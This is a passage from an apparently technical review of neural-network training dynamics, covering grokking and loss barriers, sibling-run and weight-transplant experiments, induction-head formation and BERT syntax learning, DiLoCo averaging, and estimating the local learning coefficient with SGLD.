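| Penalize that part of the gradient | Did not grok | Did not grok | Delayed |

Removing the gradient outside a small set of directions delayed or prevented grokking on every task. Xu concludes that the run is confined to a low-dimensional surface for a long time and then escapes from it. But this confinement is different from being stuck behind a loss barrier. A path that drifts along a curved set of good fits also has to leave any small set of straight directions, so the same restriction would block it too. The restriction experiments therefore do not distinguish drift from a jump.

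The noise experiments come closer to doing so. If a run had to wait for noise to carry it over a barrier, more noise should make it grok sooner. Adding noise had no effect in modular arithmetic, the task people have mostly proposed the barrier account for. The added noise helped in the Dyck task, and perhaps slightly in SCAN, where the improvement over the fastest ordinary run was smaller than the differences between ordinary runs.

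### Whether two algorithms can share a basin

Because the Fourier mechanism forms gradually, researchers disagree about what a basin contains. Some argue that one basin can contain more than one algorithm, because the Fourier mechanism was forming the whole time the weights seemed to be settling into the basin of the memorized table. Others reply that two points share a basin only if a symmetry of the network turns one into the other, so that both have the same internal parts. On that definition, a run enters a new basin whenever it gains or loses a piece of its mechanism, and it may pass through dozens during the plateau.

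Both sides accept the same measurements but define a basin differently. In the example of the table and the rule, every mixture of the two fits the training data, but each computes the answer in a different way. The mixtures form one basin if a basin is a region where straight lines between networks cross no loss barrier, and many if a basin contains only networks that are equivalent up to symmetry. The first definition is the relevant one for early commitment, because the sibling experiments measure barriers between networks, not their internal parts.

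A harder case is two networks that have both learned the Fourier mechanism but use different frequencies. Frequencies k and 113 − k give the same cosines, so there are 56 different ones for P = 113. Nanda has argued that each gives a separate solution, and that this refutes, at least for this task, the idea that all good solutions lie in a single basin once the neurons are reordered. Reordering does not turn a neuron that responds to frequency 5 into one that responds to frequency 18. The networks also use several frequencies at once, and 56 frequencies allow about 3.8 million sets of five.

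These solutions are nevertheless closely related. If we multiply every number by the same m (other than 0) and take remainders, correct sums remain correct. Relabelling a network's inputs and outputs this way turns frequency k into frequency mk and leaves its loss on the whole table unchanged. This symmetry comes from the task rather than the network's architecture, so reordering the neurons cannot reproduce it. It also does not preserve the loss on a random training set, because relabelling moves some training sums into the held-out half.

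Whether a barrier separates two frequencies depends on how the networks store them. Suppose a neuron responds to frequency 5 in one network and to frequency 18 in the other. In the averaged network it receives half of each, and when it combines a with b it also produces terms that mix frequency 5 for a with frequency 18 for b. These terms add noise to the answer because they do not depend on a + b alone. If the two networks use different neurons and directions, the average instead keeps a weakened copy of each mechanism, which is how Ito and colleagues explain the low barriers between very wide networks.

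The curved paths that Tian and colleagues found suggest that networks with different frequencies can still be connected. They tracked the loss, accuracy and distance along these paths, but not the frequencies. However, the networks had independent starting weights, so it is unlikely that both networks had the same frequencies in all ten pairs. Nanda's argument therefore seems right for linear basins and basins up to reordering, but probably wrong for connected low-loss regions.

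In this task, commitment can also be defined concretely as the choice of a set of frequencies. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the restricted loss for the final five frequencies began to fall thousands of steps before the test loss did, so the run was already building that solution during the plateau. We can't tell from this whether a different data order or a little noise at that point would have led the run to another set of frequencies.

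## Sibling runs and transplants across the grokking transition

Researchers have three ways to test how a network on the plateau relates to the solution it reaches after grokking. They can interpolate between one run's weights from before and after the transition, copy a run during the plateau and train the copies slightly differently, or transplant part of one run's weights into another run and continue training.

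### Interpolating from before to after

Interpolating across the transition means measuring the training loss on the straight line between two checkpoints, one from the plateau, when the network has only memorized its training data, and one from after it has generalized. If the loss stays low along the line, the memorizing and generalizing solutions lie in one linear basin, which would support the trapping reading for this part of the run. If the loss rises, the run may have crossed a ridge or gone around one, as the toy network did when it slid along the curve ab = 1. After finding a high barrier, an experimenter therefore also has to check whether the training loss rose on the route the run took, or search for a curved path.

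Test loss is a poor way to detect barriers here because it is high at one end of the line and low at the other. When it drops suddenly in between, either barrier formula can indicate a barrier even though the loss never rises.

Weight decay also complicates averaging the two networks, because it often shrinks the weights during grokking. If the memorizing network's weights are three times as large as the generalizing network's, they make up three quarters of the average, so the midpoint is not an even mix of the two mechanisms. Scaling both networks to the same size first does not solve this, because it changes how confident each network is and therefore its loss.

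Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) seem to have come closest to this test in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*. They trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic and plotted the loss along a line from the grokked weights towards the initial ones. The training loss had two minima on this line, and only one of them also minimized the validation loss. So the line contained a solution that fits the training data well but doesn't generalize, with higher training loss between it and the one that does. But the line was not aimed at the memorizing checkpoint, and they rescaled its direction separately for each neuron, so it was not the exact line between two networks.

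Notsawo and colleagues also measured the curvature of the loss along the run and found no significant downward curvature except during slingshots, which are sudden spikes in the loss. A run that crosses a ridge usually passes through a place where the loss curves downwards, so this is weak evidence that the run drifted most of the way and that any crossing happened during a spike.

Two other results suggest that the solutions are connected. Tian and colleagues found a curved low-loss path between two networks trained only on the training half of a harder table, x to the power y. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that estimated how many weight settings have each combination of training loss and test accuracy. Far more settings generalized than memorized, and the number did not drop sharply between the two. Neither result concerns the route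 a particular run takes, and nobody seems to have joined a memorizing checkpoint to the generalizing network from later in the same run.

### Copying a run during the plateau

Sibling runs test commitment more directly. If copies made on the plateau are linearly connected after they generalize, the run was committed before its transition. If only copies made after the transition are connected, premise 2 of the argument from late transitions is false for that run.

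Siblings rarely generalize at the same step, so the experimenter also has to decide when to compare them. At a fixed step, one may have generalized while the other is still on the plateau, and the barrier between them then partly reflects the difference in timing. Comparing the siblings when each first reaches, say, 95% test accuracy makes the endpoints about equally accurate, but the networks have then trained for different lengths of time and may have weights of different sizes.

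Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, matched their checkpoints by accuracy. They ran the test on three tasks and disturbed the copies with short changes in weight decay, which they call pulses. Their main runs all used the full training set at every step, so an epoch is one update and there is no minibatch noise.

| Task | What the network has to tell | Baseline runs | Copies trained |
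|---|---|---|---|
| Parity matching | Whether two numbers from 0 to 47 are both odd or both even, or differ | 30 | 81,190 |
| Sparse parity | Whether the sum of three particular bits out of 50 is odd | 24 | 89,750 |
| Modular addition | The remainder of x + y divided by 67 | 16 | 68,320 |
| Total | | 70 | 239,260 |

They copied a run every 25 epochs, from when it first answered all its training examples correctly until 1,000 epochs before it reached 95% test accuracy. At each of these points, they trained ten copies from the full saved state, including the optimizer state. In each copy, they raised or lowered the weight decay by between 0.05 and 0.25 for 500 epochs, then restored the normal value.

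In parity matching, weight decay is normally 5.0, and the strongest pulse raised it by only 5%. At the learning rate of 0.001, weight decay normally shrinks each weight by 0.5% per epoch, and the strongest pulse raises this to 0.525%. Over 500 epochs, the extra shrinkage would reduce the weights by about 12% if the gradient did not counteract it.

In the example run, a network trained on parity matching fitted its training data at epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy at about epoch 9,600. Pulses before about epoch 5,000 had no consistent effect on timing, so a stronger pulse could make a copy generalize either earlier or later. Many of these copies also reached solutions separated from the original run's by a test-loss barrier.

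The pattern changed between epochs 5,000 and 5,500. After that, raising the weight decay made the network generalize earlier and lowering it made the network generalize later, and stronger pulses shifted the timing more. The barrier also fell quickly towards zero, though it stayed higher for the strongest pulses. So pulses could still change when the network generalized, but they could no longer send it to a linearly separated solution. Test accuracy was still at chance, and the network did not generalize for about another 4,000 epochs.

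Lin and Wang used Entezari and colleagues' formula to compute each barrier from 51 evenly spaced points on the line between the original network and the copy. They call the change canalization, a word the biologist Conrad Waddington introduced for how a developing organism becomes harder to divert from its course.

The run therefore settled on its solution more than 4,600 epochs after it had fitted the data, and well before its test accuracy showed this. The image classifiers committed early in training, while they were still making many mistakes on their training data. Here the data left the solution undetermined for more than half of the run, so something other than the data had to determine it.

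### Whether the barrier fell for another reason

Lin and Wang tested whether the barrier fell only because later copies had less time to drift apart. In each of three parity-matching runs, they compared two sets of copies, one starting when the consistent timing effect first appeared and the other 500 epochs earlier. They tracked the direction of the weight updates for several thousand epochs, reduced to the two dimensions in which the directions varied most. The earlier copies clearly departed from the original run, while the later ones largely followed it. Because the two sets started only 500 epochs apart, the difference in time is unlikely to be the main explanation, although two dimensions leave out most of the weights' movement.

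Shrinking weights do not explain the change either. Throughout the plateau in the parity-matching runs, the average weight norm stayed within about 4% of its value when the network fitted the data. Changes in the norm were also almost uncorrelated with changes in how orderly the timing effects were. Weight decay acted on the weights the whole time, but the gradient roughly cancelled its effect on their overall size.

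The choice of runs is a more serious limitation. Lin and Wang trained 1,000 networks on parity matching, of which 105 had a long plateau followed by a sharp rise and a high final accuracy, and they analysed the first 30. For sparse parity, 24 of 508 networks qualified. The results for these two tasks therefore describe unusually clean cases of grokking. The barriers also leave out copies that had not reached 95% test accuracy by epoch 40,000, because those copies have no endpoint to compare, and they may be the ones whose course a pulse changed most.

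Lin and Wang used all 16 of their modular addition runs, and the results were very consistent across seeds. Modular addition is the exception to the pattern, because the barriers were already low well before the timing effects became orderly. So a network can settle on a linear basin well before it begins to respond predictably to weight decay, and the near-coincidence of the two in parity matching is not a general rule.

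One possible reason is that the initial weights already favour particular frequencies. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), frequencies compete during training, and those that start with a larger magnitude and better-aligned phases have the advantage. The winning frequency's magnitude then grows exponentially while the others grow slowly. Copies of one run share their initial weights and all training before the pulse, so if the competition is nearly over when the network fits its training data, a weak pulse afterwards cannot change the result. Measuring the frequencies in the copies would test this, but Lin and Wang did not do so.

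They also tried an l1 penalty on addition with P = 97. This kind of regularization is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights and tends to push many of them to zero. The pulses changed the strength of the penalty by 15% to 75% for 500 updates. Raising the penalty again made the network generalize earlier and lowering it delayed generalization, but the effect began to depend on the size of the pulse only shortly before the network generalized.

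The test-loss barrier stayed close to zero for most of the l1 experiment, but the training-loss barrier was high for early pulses and collapsed for late ones. The test loss alone would suggest that these networks had committed to a solution almost from the start. The two barriers may differ because two networks can share a rule while fitting particular training examples differently, so averaging them preserves the rule but damages the fit.

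### What the pulses show about late transitions

The argument from late transitions depends on a new mechanism appearing after commitment, and the parity-matching runs come close to such a case. Lin and Wang looked for early signs of the parity rule in four of these runs. They split the network's output into the part that follows the rule and the remainder, much as Nanda and colleagues did with the restricted loss. The rule-following part did no better than chance on test examples until about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss began to fall. The pattern of activity that represents the rule was also nearly absent from the last hidden layer during the plateau.

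As far as these measures can detect, the network acquired the rule thousands of epochs after the pulses had stopped changing its linear basin, which counts against the refinement reading. The endpoint reading is still consistent with the results, because siblings copied long before the new ability appeared still ended up linearly connected when they acquired it. A defender of the refinement reading could reply that the mechanism really began around epoch 5,000, when something in the weights must have changed because the responses to the pulses did. To make this convincing, they would need to identify what changed.

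These barriers were all measured between two generalizing networks, never between a generalizing network and the memorizing one it came from, so the experiment cannot show whether a run leaves the region it occupied on the plateau. Lin and Wang interpret their results as slow drift through a connected region, in line with Boursier and colleagues' theory, and the smooth effect of weight decay on timing fits that interpretation.

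The commitment time also depends on the disturbance, as Kwok and colleagues found for image classifiers. Chan and colleagues used a much gentler disturbance. They trained a one-layer transformer, without minibatch noise, to compute the remainder when x² + y is divided by 67, and made copies at epochs 0, 100 and 1,000. To each copy they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 per weight, which was too small to affect performance.

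Copies from epoch 0 drifted apart at first, then the correlation between their weights levelled off during the plateau and fell again around the time they generalized. Copies from epochs 100 and 1,000 stayed almost perfectly correlated for a long time and separated only slightly at the end. The network began to memorize at around epoch 100, so its path was already hard to disturb soon after it fitted the data.

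Chan and colleagues interpret the late separation as a sign of many nearby solutions within one basin. But they measured correlations, not barriers, and Frankle and colleagues' siblings were far apart and still linearly connected, so correlations can't show whether a barrier exists. In a rougher intervention in the same paper, Chan and colleagues randomly swapped about 1% of the values in each layer's weights whenever a run's path became too straight, and the networks generalized much sooner. Apparently a run can leave its narrow path on the plateau and still find a solution that generalizes, though not necessarily the one it would otherwise have reached.

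Sibling runs can differ even without a deliberate disturbance. In the 12,000-weight networks in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), changing only the order of floating-point additions changed whether a run grokked for about a sixth of the random seeds, though the overall share of runs that grokked stayed about the same. A sibling experiment therefore needs control pairs with no deliberate disturbance, and enough seeds that a few accidental differences do not decide the result.

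### Transplanting the direction of the weights

Researchers can use a transplant to test which part of a half-trained network determines its final solution. They copy part of run B's weights into run A and continue training. If A then reaches B's solution, the copied weights were enough to determine it. If A still reaches the solution it would have reached without the transplant, the weights A kept determined the outcome.

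Truong (2026), in *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, split the weight vector w into its length and its direction:

w = r · u

Here r is the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and u is a vector of length 1. Truong trained one-layer transformers on addition and multiplication with P = 59 and formed ten pairs of runs for each task, with no run in more than one pair. Truong took a checkpoint of each run from before it grokked, combined the norm of one checkpoint in each pair with the direction of the other, and continued training.

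To identify the solution the network reached, Truong measured how strongly each frequency appears in the vectors the network uses to represent numbers. The lean in the table below is the similarity of this spectrum to run B's final spectrum minus its similarity to run A's, so it is negative if the network ended up more like A and positive if more like B.

| Starting weights | Average lean, addition | Average lean, multiplication |
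|---|---|---|
| A's direction, B's norm | −0.719 | −0.719 |
| A's direction, average of the two norms | −0.707 | −0.736 |
| B's direction, A's norm | +0.478 | +0.725 |
| Random direction, as far from A's as B's is | −0.031 | −0.051 |

In all 40 networks that combined one run's norm with the other's direction, the final frequencies were more like those of the run that supplied the direction. B's direction is far from A's, and moving A's weights that far in any direction might change the outcome, so random directions served as a control. These directions led to solutions that leaned towards neither run, so the result with B's direction depends on what B had learned.

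B's direction with A's norm is simply B's network with every weight multiplied by the same number, so calling this a transplant makes it sound more surprising than it is. The 40 results show that a memorizing network can be scaled up or down, trained further, and still end up with roughly the frequencies it was heading for. The experiment is therefore a kind of sibling test in which the disturbance is a change of scale, and it suggests that these networks had largely settled on their frequencies before they generalized. Borrowing another run's norm had a modest effect on timing, moving the time of grokking about 30% of the way towards that run's.

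Truong also mixed the two directions, which is closer to a real transplant. An ordinary average of two nearly perpendicular directions is about 29% shorter than either, so it would change the norm as well. Truong moved along the arc between them instead:

u(t) = [sin((1 − t)φ) · u_A + sin(tφ) · u_B] / sin φ

where φ is the angle between the directions and t runs from 0 (A's direction) to 1 (B's). Each mixture had A's norm, and Truong trained it until it grokked.

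The final frequencies stayed like A's up to some value of t, then switched to being like B's. On average, 82% to 88% of the total change happened within a single step of 0.25 in t. Truong located the switching point by repeated halving and found that it depended on the norm of run A, the recipient. When the recipient had a high norm and was still far from grokking, the switch came at t between 0.24 and 0.30 for addition and between 0.24 and 0.44 for multiplication. When it had a low norm and was close to grokking, the switch came between 0.64 and 0.89 for addition and between 0.68 and 0.86 for multiplication. The two groups did not overlap in any of the 20 pairs.

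A sharp switch would be expected if a boundary separates the two solutions and training moves each starting point away from it. The result also suggests that a network becomes harder to divert as it approaches grokking, as in Lin and Wang's experiment. But Truong did not measure the loss along the arc, so the switch is not evidence of a loss barrier. The role of the norm is also uncertain. Truong chose pairs with very different norms, so a high-norm recipient usually had a low-norm donor that was closer to grokking. The more advanced network may determine the solution over more of the arc, and its norm may only reflect how far it has progressed.

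The choice of optimizer state did not matter much. Truong repeated the experiments with a fresh optimizer state, with A's and with B's, and the lean had the expected sign in every pair except one. The measure of identity is a proxy, since it covers only the vectors that represent numbers, not the rest of the mechanism. Truong tested one architecture on two closely related tasks.

Truong's runs also kept changing after they had generalized. Across 32 runs per task, the median network completed half of its remaining movement towards its final frequencies about 350 steps after test accuracy rose, and 90% of it after 1,250 to 1,850 steps, depending on the task. No two of the 32 runs ended with the same frequencies.

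This matters for Lin and Wang's barriers because they took their checkpoints when each network first reached 95% test accuracy. If their networks also kept reorganizing after that, barriers might appear or vanish over the next couple of thousand epochs, and the commitment time would then depend on how long one waited. Repeating the measurement after a fixed delay would show whether it does.

Both papers are 2026 preprints on very small networks, and neither seems to have been independently replicated. The missing comparison between a memorizing network and the same network later in training would need little new computation. Lin and Wang saved checkpoints throughout their baseline runs and offer them on request, so someone could measure the training loss between the networks at epochs 5,500 and 9,600 of their example run without training anything.

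## Induction heads and grammar in language-model pretraining

Abrupt changes also occur in much larger networks trained on ordinary text. The best-studied case is the formation of induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head raises the probability of "sat".

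### How two heads form an induction head

An attention head gives every token three vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, attends most to the tokens whose keys match best, and passes their values on to the current position. An induction head relies on another head in an earlier layer, and the two work in three steps:

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "sat" then also holds the information that "cat" came just before.
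2. In the later layer, the induction head makes its keys from this copied information and its query from the current token. The current token is the second "cat", so its query matches the key at "sat".
3. The induction head copies the token it attends to, which makes "sat" more likely as the next word.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. During the repeat, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time and raise that token's probability. Memorizing common word pairs would not help, because the sequence is random.

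GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, showed signs of a different mechanism, in which the earlier head finds the previous "cat" and copies its position, and the induction head attends one position further on. So two models can both have induction heads but compute the same thing differently.

### The bump in the loss

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning, meaning how much better a model predicts when it has more text before it. Their score is the average loss on the 50th token of a text minus the average loss on the 500th. They followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion weights. In models with more than one layer, the score started below 0.15, rose abruptly to about 0.4, and stayed there. At 0.4, the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th.

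Induction heads formed in the same window, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training text, or 1 to 3 billion in the small models. The overall loss also briefly fell faster, leaving a bump in an otherwise steadily flattening curve. Some predictions got worse. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursley" after its first appearance but worse at "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

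One-layer models showed no such change. This fits the mechanism, since in the first layer a key depends only on its own token, while an induction head needs a key that depends on the token before. Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by letting each head mix the two keys:

new key at position j = s · k(j) + (1 − s) · k(j − 1)

Each head learns its own s, between 0 and 1. With this modification, one-layer models also went through the change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than they had without it.

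They also removed heads one at a time from trained models. In small models built only from attention layers, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads. The case is weaker for larger models, as their own summary of the evidence shows. (MLP layers, which most transformers have, process each token separately.)

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
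|---|---|---|---|
| They produce some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They did not remove heads from the large models, and had only about 15 snapshots of each. Other mechanisms that combine heads from different layers might also form in the same window. They trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much the change varies between runs.

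### Predicting when induction heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, give a formula for the onset. They trained GPT-2-style models with different batch sizes B (sequences per update) and context sizes C (tokens per sequence), and added six public Pythia models. For each of the 35 models, they fitted three straight segments to the curve that tracks the strongest induction head, and took the first bend as the onset. The number of updates before the onset is then approximately

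U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

Multiplying by B · C gives the number of tokens, e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38. When the batch size doubles, the onset therefore comes after about 23% fewer updates but about 55% more tokens. Model size made no detectable difference from 50 million to 7 billion weights.

The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates the formula's accuracy because both counts include the factor B · C, which varies enormously between the models. Predicting the onset for models left out of the fit is a better test, and there the formula mostly explained 80% to 90% of the variation.

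The formula is less accurate for Olsson and colleagues' small models. Each training step used about a million tokens, in about 128 sequences of 8,192. The formula predicts an onset at about 370 million tokens, but the change came at 1 to 3 billion. Their contexts were longer than those used to fit the formula, and their learning rate was still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens. Either could explain the difference.

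Whether induction heads form also depends on the training text. Aoyama and colleagues generated sequences in which they controlled how often a token reappeared and how often the same token followed it again. Induction heads formed when 10% of tokens were reappearances and the same token followed 90% of the time. They did not form when 90% of tokens were reappearances and the same token followed 10% of the time, although the number of repeated pairs was the same. How reliably the same token followed therefore mattered more than how often tokens reappeared.

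Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their configurations with three random seeds, and the onset of the transition hardly varied. This is some evidence that the transition is not a chance escape over a barrier, because the time to a single chance escape should differ widely between runs. The jumps that Baherwani and colleagues saw later in training did come at different times in different runs.

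Models that formed induction heads earlier were not always better. With the context size fixed and one billion tokens of training, increasing the batch size lowered the final loss up to 64 sequences and raised it beyond that. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether models that form induction heads earlier end up with different solutions.

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* studies a simpler version of the transition. Its transformers learn sequences generated by Markov chains, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The models first give every symbol equal probability, then predict symbols by how often each has appeared in the sequence, and then switch rapidly to predicting them by how often each has followed the current symbol. If A has been followed by B three times and by C once, a model at the last stage gives B a probability of about 75% after A. The paper reports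 evidence that the simpler solutions delay the final one.

### Grammar in BERT

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* reports a similar competition between strategies in BERT, a masked language model. In trained BERTs, some attention heads specialize in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. The researchers call this syntactic attention structure. They measured it by choosing the best head for each type of relation and counting how often that head attended most to the correct word.

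In three runs with different seeds, this score rose abruptly during a steep fall in the loss, at around 20,000 to 30,000 steps each time. Grammatical ability, measured by the BLiMP test, rose shortly afterwards. BLiMP consists of pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself", and a model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Both jumps remained when the researchers replaced the scores with continuous measures, so pass-or-fail scoring does not explain them.

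To test whether the first change caused the second, they added a term to the loss:

L = L_MLM + λ · (sum of attention weights between grammatically linked words)

L_MLM is the ordinary loss on the missing words. A positive λ penalizes syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 and 300,000 steps. A grammar score of 0.5 is what guessing would give.

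| Syntactic attention | Loss, 100,000 | Loss, 300,000 | Grammar, 100,000 | Grammar, 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training prevented the jump in grammar performance. The size of the gap at 300,000 steps is uncertain because the standard errors are 0.05, but the suppressed models also did worse at the earlier checkpoint, where the standard errors were smaller. The penalty used for suppression may also have affected other features that depend on the same attention weights.

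The effect of temporary suppression depended on when it ended. The suppressed models had their own sudden improvement at about step 6,000, when they apparently began to make more use of words further away in the text. If the researchers lifted the penalty before this, syntactic attention formed earlier and more strongly than usual. If they lifted it well after, the usual spike did not occur. Lifting it during the improvement produced the worst models.

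This looks like a kind of early commitment, in which a network that has taken one route can no longer make the later transition that occurs on the other. But the researchers did not measure barriers between the two kinds of network, and they changed the loss itself, which is a much larger disturbance than the minibatch noise in an ordinary sibling experiment.

After 300,000 steps, models with just 3,000 steps of suppression were no better or worse overall than ordinary ones. Their internal representations were about as similar to those of ordinary models as two ordinary runs' are to each other. Their predictions, however, still differed from those of ordinary models by more than two ordinary runs' do.

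Five public BERT runs with different seeds and saved checkpoints went through the same early changes. But among 25 finished BERT models, also trained with different seeds, those with stronger syntactic attention were no better at grammar and had no lower loss. This does not contradict the suppression experiment, because all 25 models had presumably formed the structure, and the paper suggests that it may only need to reach some threshold for grammar to improve.

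### A common order of learning

The wider behaviour of language models also changes in a regular order. Michaelov and colleagues found a progression from single words to increasingly long sequences in every model they tested. The models ranged from 14 million to 12 billion weights and covered two collections of training text. The tests used sentences absent from the training data and sequences of up to five words.

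As the models' predictions came to resemble the statistics of longer sequences, they resembled those of shorter ones less, and this shift went further in larger models. A word's frequency, its frequency after the preceding words, and its similarity in meaning to the rest of the sentence together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words. Different seeds gave almost identical curves.

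This regularity shows that models learn in a common order, but not that they end up in the same basin. Pythia models all pass through these phases, yet Li and Shen found a high barrier between independently trained ones until they accounted for symmetries.

The same caution applies to induction heads. Two runs may form them after the same number of tokens but in different heads, or one run may use the different mechanism that Olsson and colleagues saw in GPT-2.

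### Early on one clock, undated on another

These changes happen early relative to the whole training run. Olsson and colleagues put the induction window at 1% to 2% of training for large models. Their small models trained for only about 10 billion tokens, so the same change came 10% to 30% of the way through training. For Pythia, which trained on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, Aoyama and colleagues' formula gives an onset at about step 390, or 0.3% of the run. BERT's syntactic transition ended by about step 30,000, which is 3% of the planned million steps and 10% of the 300,000 that the researchers analysed.

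Olsson and colleagues' models never saw the same text twice, so it makes little sense to time their transitions from the point when a network has fitted its training data.

The argument from late transitions depends on when induction heads form relative to commitment, and none of these studies measured when commitment happens. If language models commit at a similar share of training to image classifiers, induction heads in large models form before commitment or at about the same time. The Pythia run whose later checkpoints were linearly connected also suggests this, since averaging them began to help only about twenty times later in training than the predicted onset of induction heads. If induction heads do form first, they are not evidence for premise 2, which requires a new mechanism to form after commitment. They do not support early commitment either, because a new mechanism before commitment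 is compatible with any view of what happens afterwards.

### Training apart and averaging

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence about barriers during pretraining. It describes a method for training on computers with slow connections between them. Eight groups of machines, called workers, receive identical copies of a model, and each trains alone for 500 steps on a different kind of text. The method then averages the eight changes in the weights, uses the average to update a shared model, and sends that model back to all the workers. In the main experiment, Douillard, Feng and colleagues first trained a model with 150 million weights normally for 24,000 steps and then ran 128 such rounds.

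The measure was perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, so lower is better. The final model reached 15.02. An ordinary run with eight times the batch size, on the same amount of data, reached 15.30, and one with the normal batch size reached 16.23. If a high barrier had separated the workers at the end of each round, the next round would have started from a damaged model, and 128 such rounds would probably not have matched ordinary training.

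The workers are like sibling runs, but they spend only 500 steps apart, about 0.6% of the run, and a barrier between siblings can take longer than that to form. Perplexity was 2.9% higher when the workers trained alone for 1,000 steps than when they trained alone for 50, a rise of about 0.03 in the loss. The update also includes momentum from earlier rounds, and the method performed poorly when Douillard and colleagues used a plain average instead.

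DiLoCo also worked when the workers started from random weights instead of a pretrained model, with perplexity only about 0.1 higher. Most image classifiers have not committed to a solution at initialization, so the success of repeated averaging by itself shows only that workers can train separately for short periods without harm, not that a language model has committed to a solution.

The run from random weights may also have included the induction transition. With 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that induction heads would begin to form at about step 780. If the workers synchronized every 500 steps, as in the main experiment, they would have been training separately at that point, and averaging them did little harm. However, the formula may not hold under DiLoCo's unusual updates, and Douillard and colleagues report the model's perplexity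 but not the behaviour of its heads.

None of these studies copied a run before and after the induction bump, trained the copies to the end and measured the barriers between them. Such an experiment could show whether the copies reach different solutions when the heads form. Suppose two copies form the same mechanism in different pairs of heads. The match score between query and key depends on the product of two strengths: how strongly the earlier head writes the previous token and how strongly the later head reads it. Averaging the two networks halves both strengths for each pair, so the match score falls to a quarter.

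Attention depends exponentially on this score. If the correct token has a score of 8 and 100 other tokens have a score of 0, the induction head gives the correct token 97% of its attention. If the correct token's score is 2, it gets only 7%. The averaged network would contain both pairs of heads, but neither would work well, and the loss on repeated text would rise. The experiment would therefore need to measure the barrier on repeated sequences as well as on ordinary text. Aoyama and colleagues' formula would help choose the checkpoints, since it estimates the onset before training starts.

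## Stagewise development and changes in degeneracy

The formation of induction heads is one step in a longer sequence of changes. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for the whole sequence in two small transformers by tracking the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is lower for more degenerate solutions. They divided training into stages at the points where the LLC levelled off. This method can find a transition without prior knowledge of what the network will learn. But it does not measure loss barriers, so a new stage is not necessarily a new basin.

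### Estimating the LLC from a checkpoint

The exact LLC describes volumes in a space with as many dimensions as the network has weights, and nobody can compute these directly for a large network. Edmund Lau and colleagues proposed estimating it with a random walk that starts at the checkpoint w*. Each step moves the weights slightly downhill on a minibatch, pulls them slightly back towards w*, and adds random noise:

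w ← w − (ε/2) [nβ ∇ℓ(w) + γ (w − w*)] + noise of variance ε

Here ℓ is the loss, ε is the step size, nβ sets how much the loss counts relative to the noise, and γ is the strength of the pull. This procedure is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The estimate is then

LLC ≈ nβ · (average loss along the walk − loss at w*)

If the loss rises in every direction, the noise keeps pushing the walk to higher loss. At a more degenerate point, much of the noise moves the walk in directions where the loss rises little. Suppose the loss is x² + y², nβ is 21.7 and there is no pull. The average loss along the walk is 0.023 per direction, or 0.046 in total, and multiplying the total by 21.7 gives 1, the correct LLC. For x⁴ + y⁴, the average loss is half as high and the estimate is 0.5, which is also correct.

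The pull keeps the walk near the checkpoint, but it also changes the result. A direction in which the loss rises as c·x² should contribute 1/2, but with the pull it contributes

(1/2) · 1 / (1 + γ/(2nβc))

For their language model, Hoogland and colleagues used nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100. With these settings, a direction with c = 2.3 contributes half of its true value to the estimate, and one with c = 0.1 contributes about 4%. The estimate therefore depends partly on curvature, although the exact LLC does not. The model has 3.4 million weights, and its LLC estimates are around 100. An ordinary bowl with that many dimensions has an LLC of 1.7 million. Some of this gap is real degeneracy and some comes from the pull, so it is safer to look at how the estimate changes between checkpoints than at its value.

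The definition of the LLC also applies only at a minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't one. If the loss slopes at the checkpoint, the walk drifts downhill and the estimate comes out too low. On a constant slope with a gradient of length g, the error is −(nβg)²/γ. With the language-model settings, a gradient of length 1 lowers the estimate by 4.7, or by 471 if γ were 1. A direction in which the loss curves downwards as −c·x² also lowers the estimate, by 0.38 if c = 1. Once c exceeds about 2.3, the pull can no longer stop the walk from running away downhill. Hoogland and colleagues saw negative estimates of this kind when the pull was too weak. A stronger pull reduces these errors but hides more of the shallow directions.

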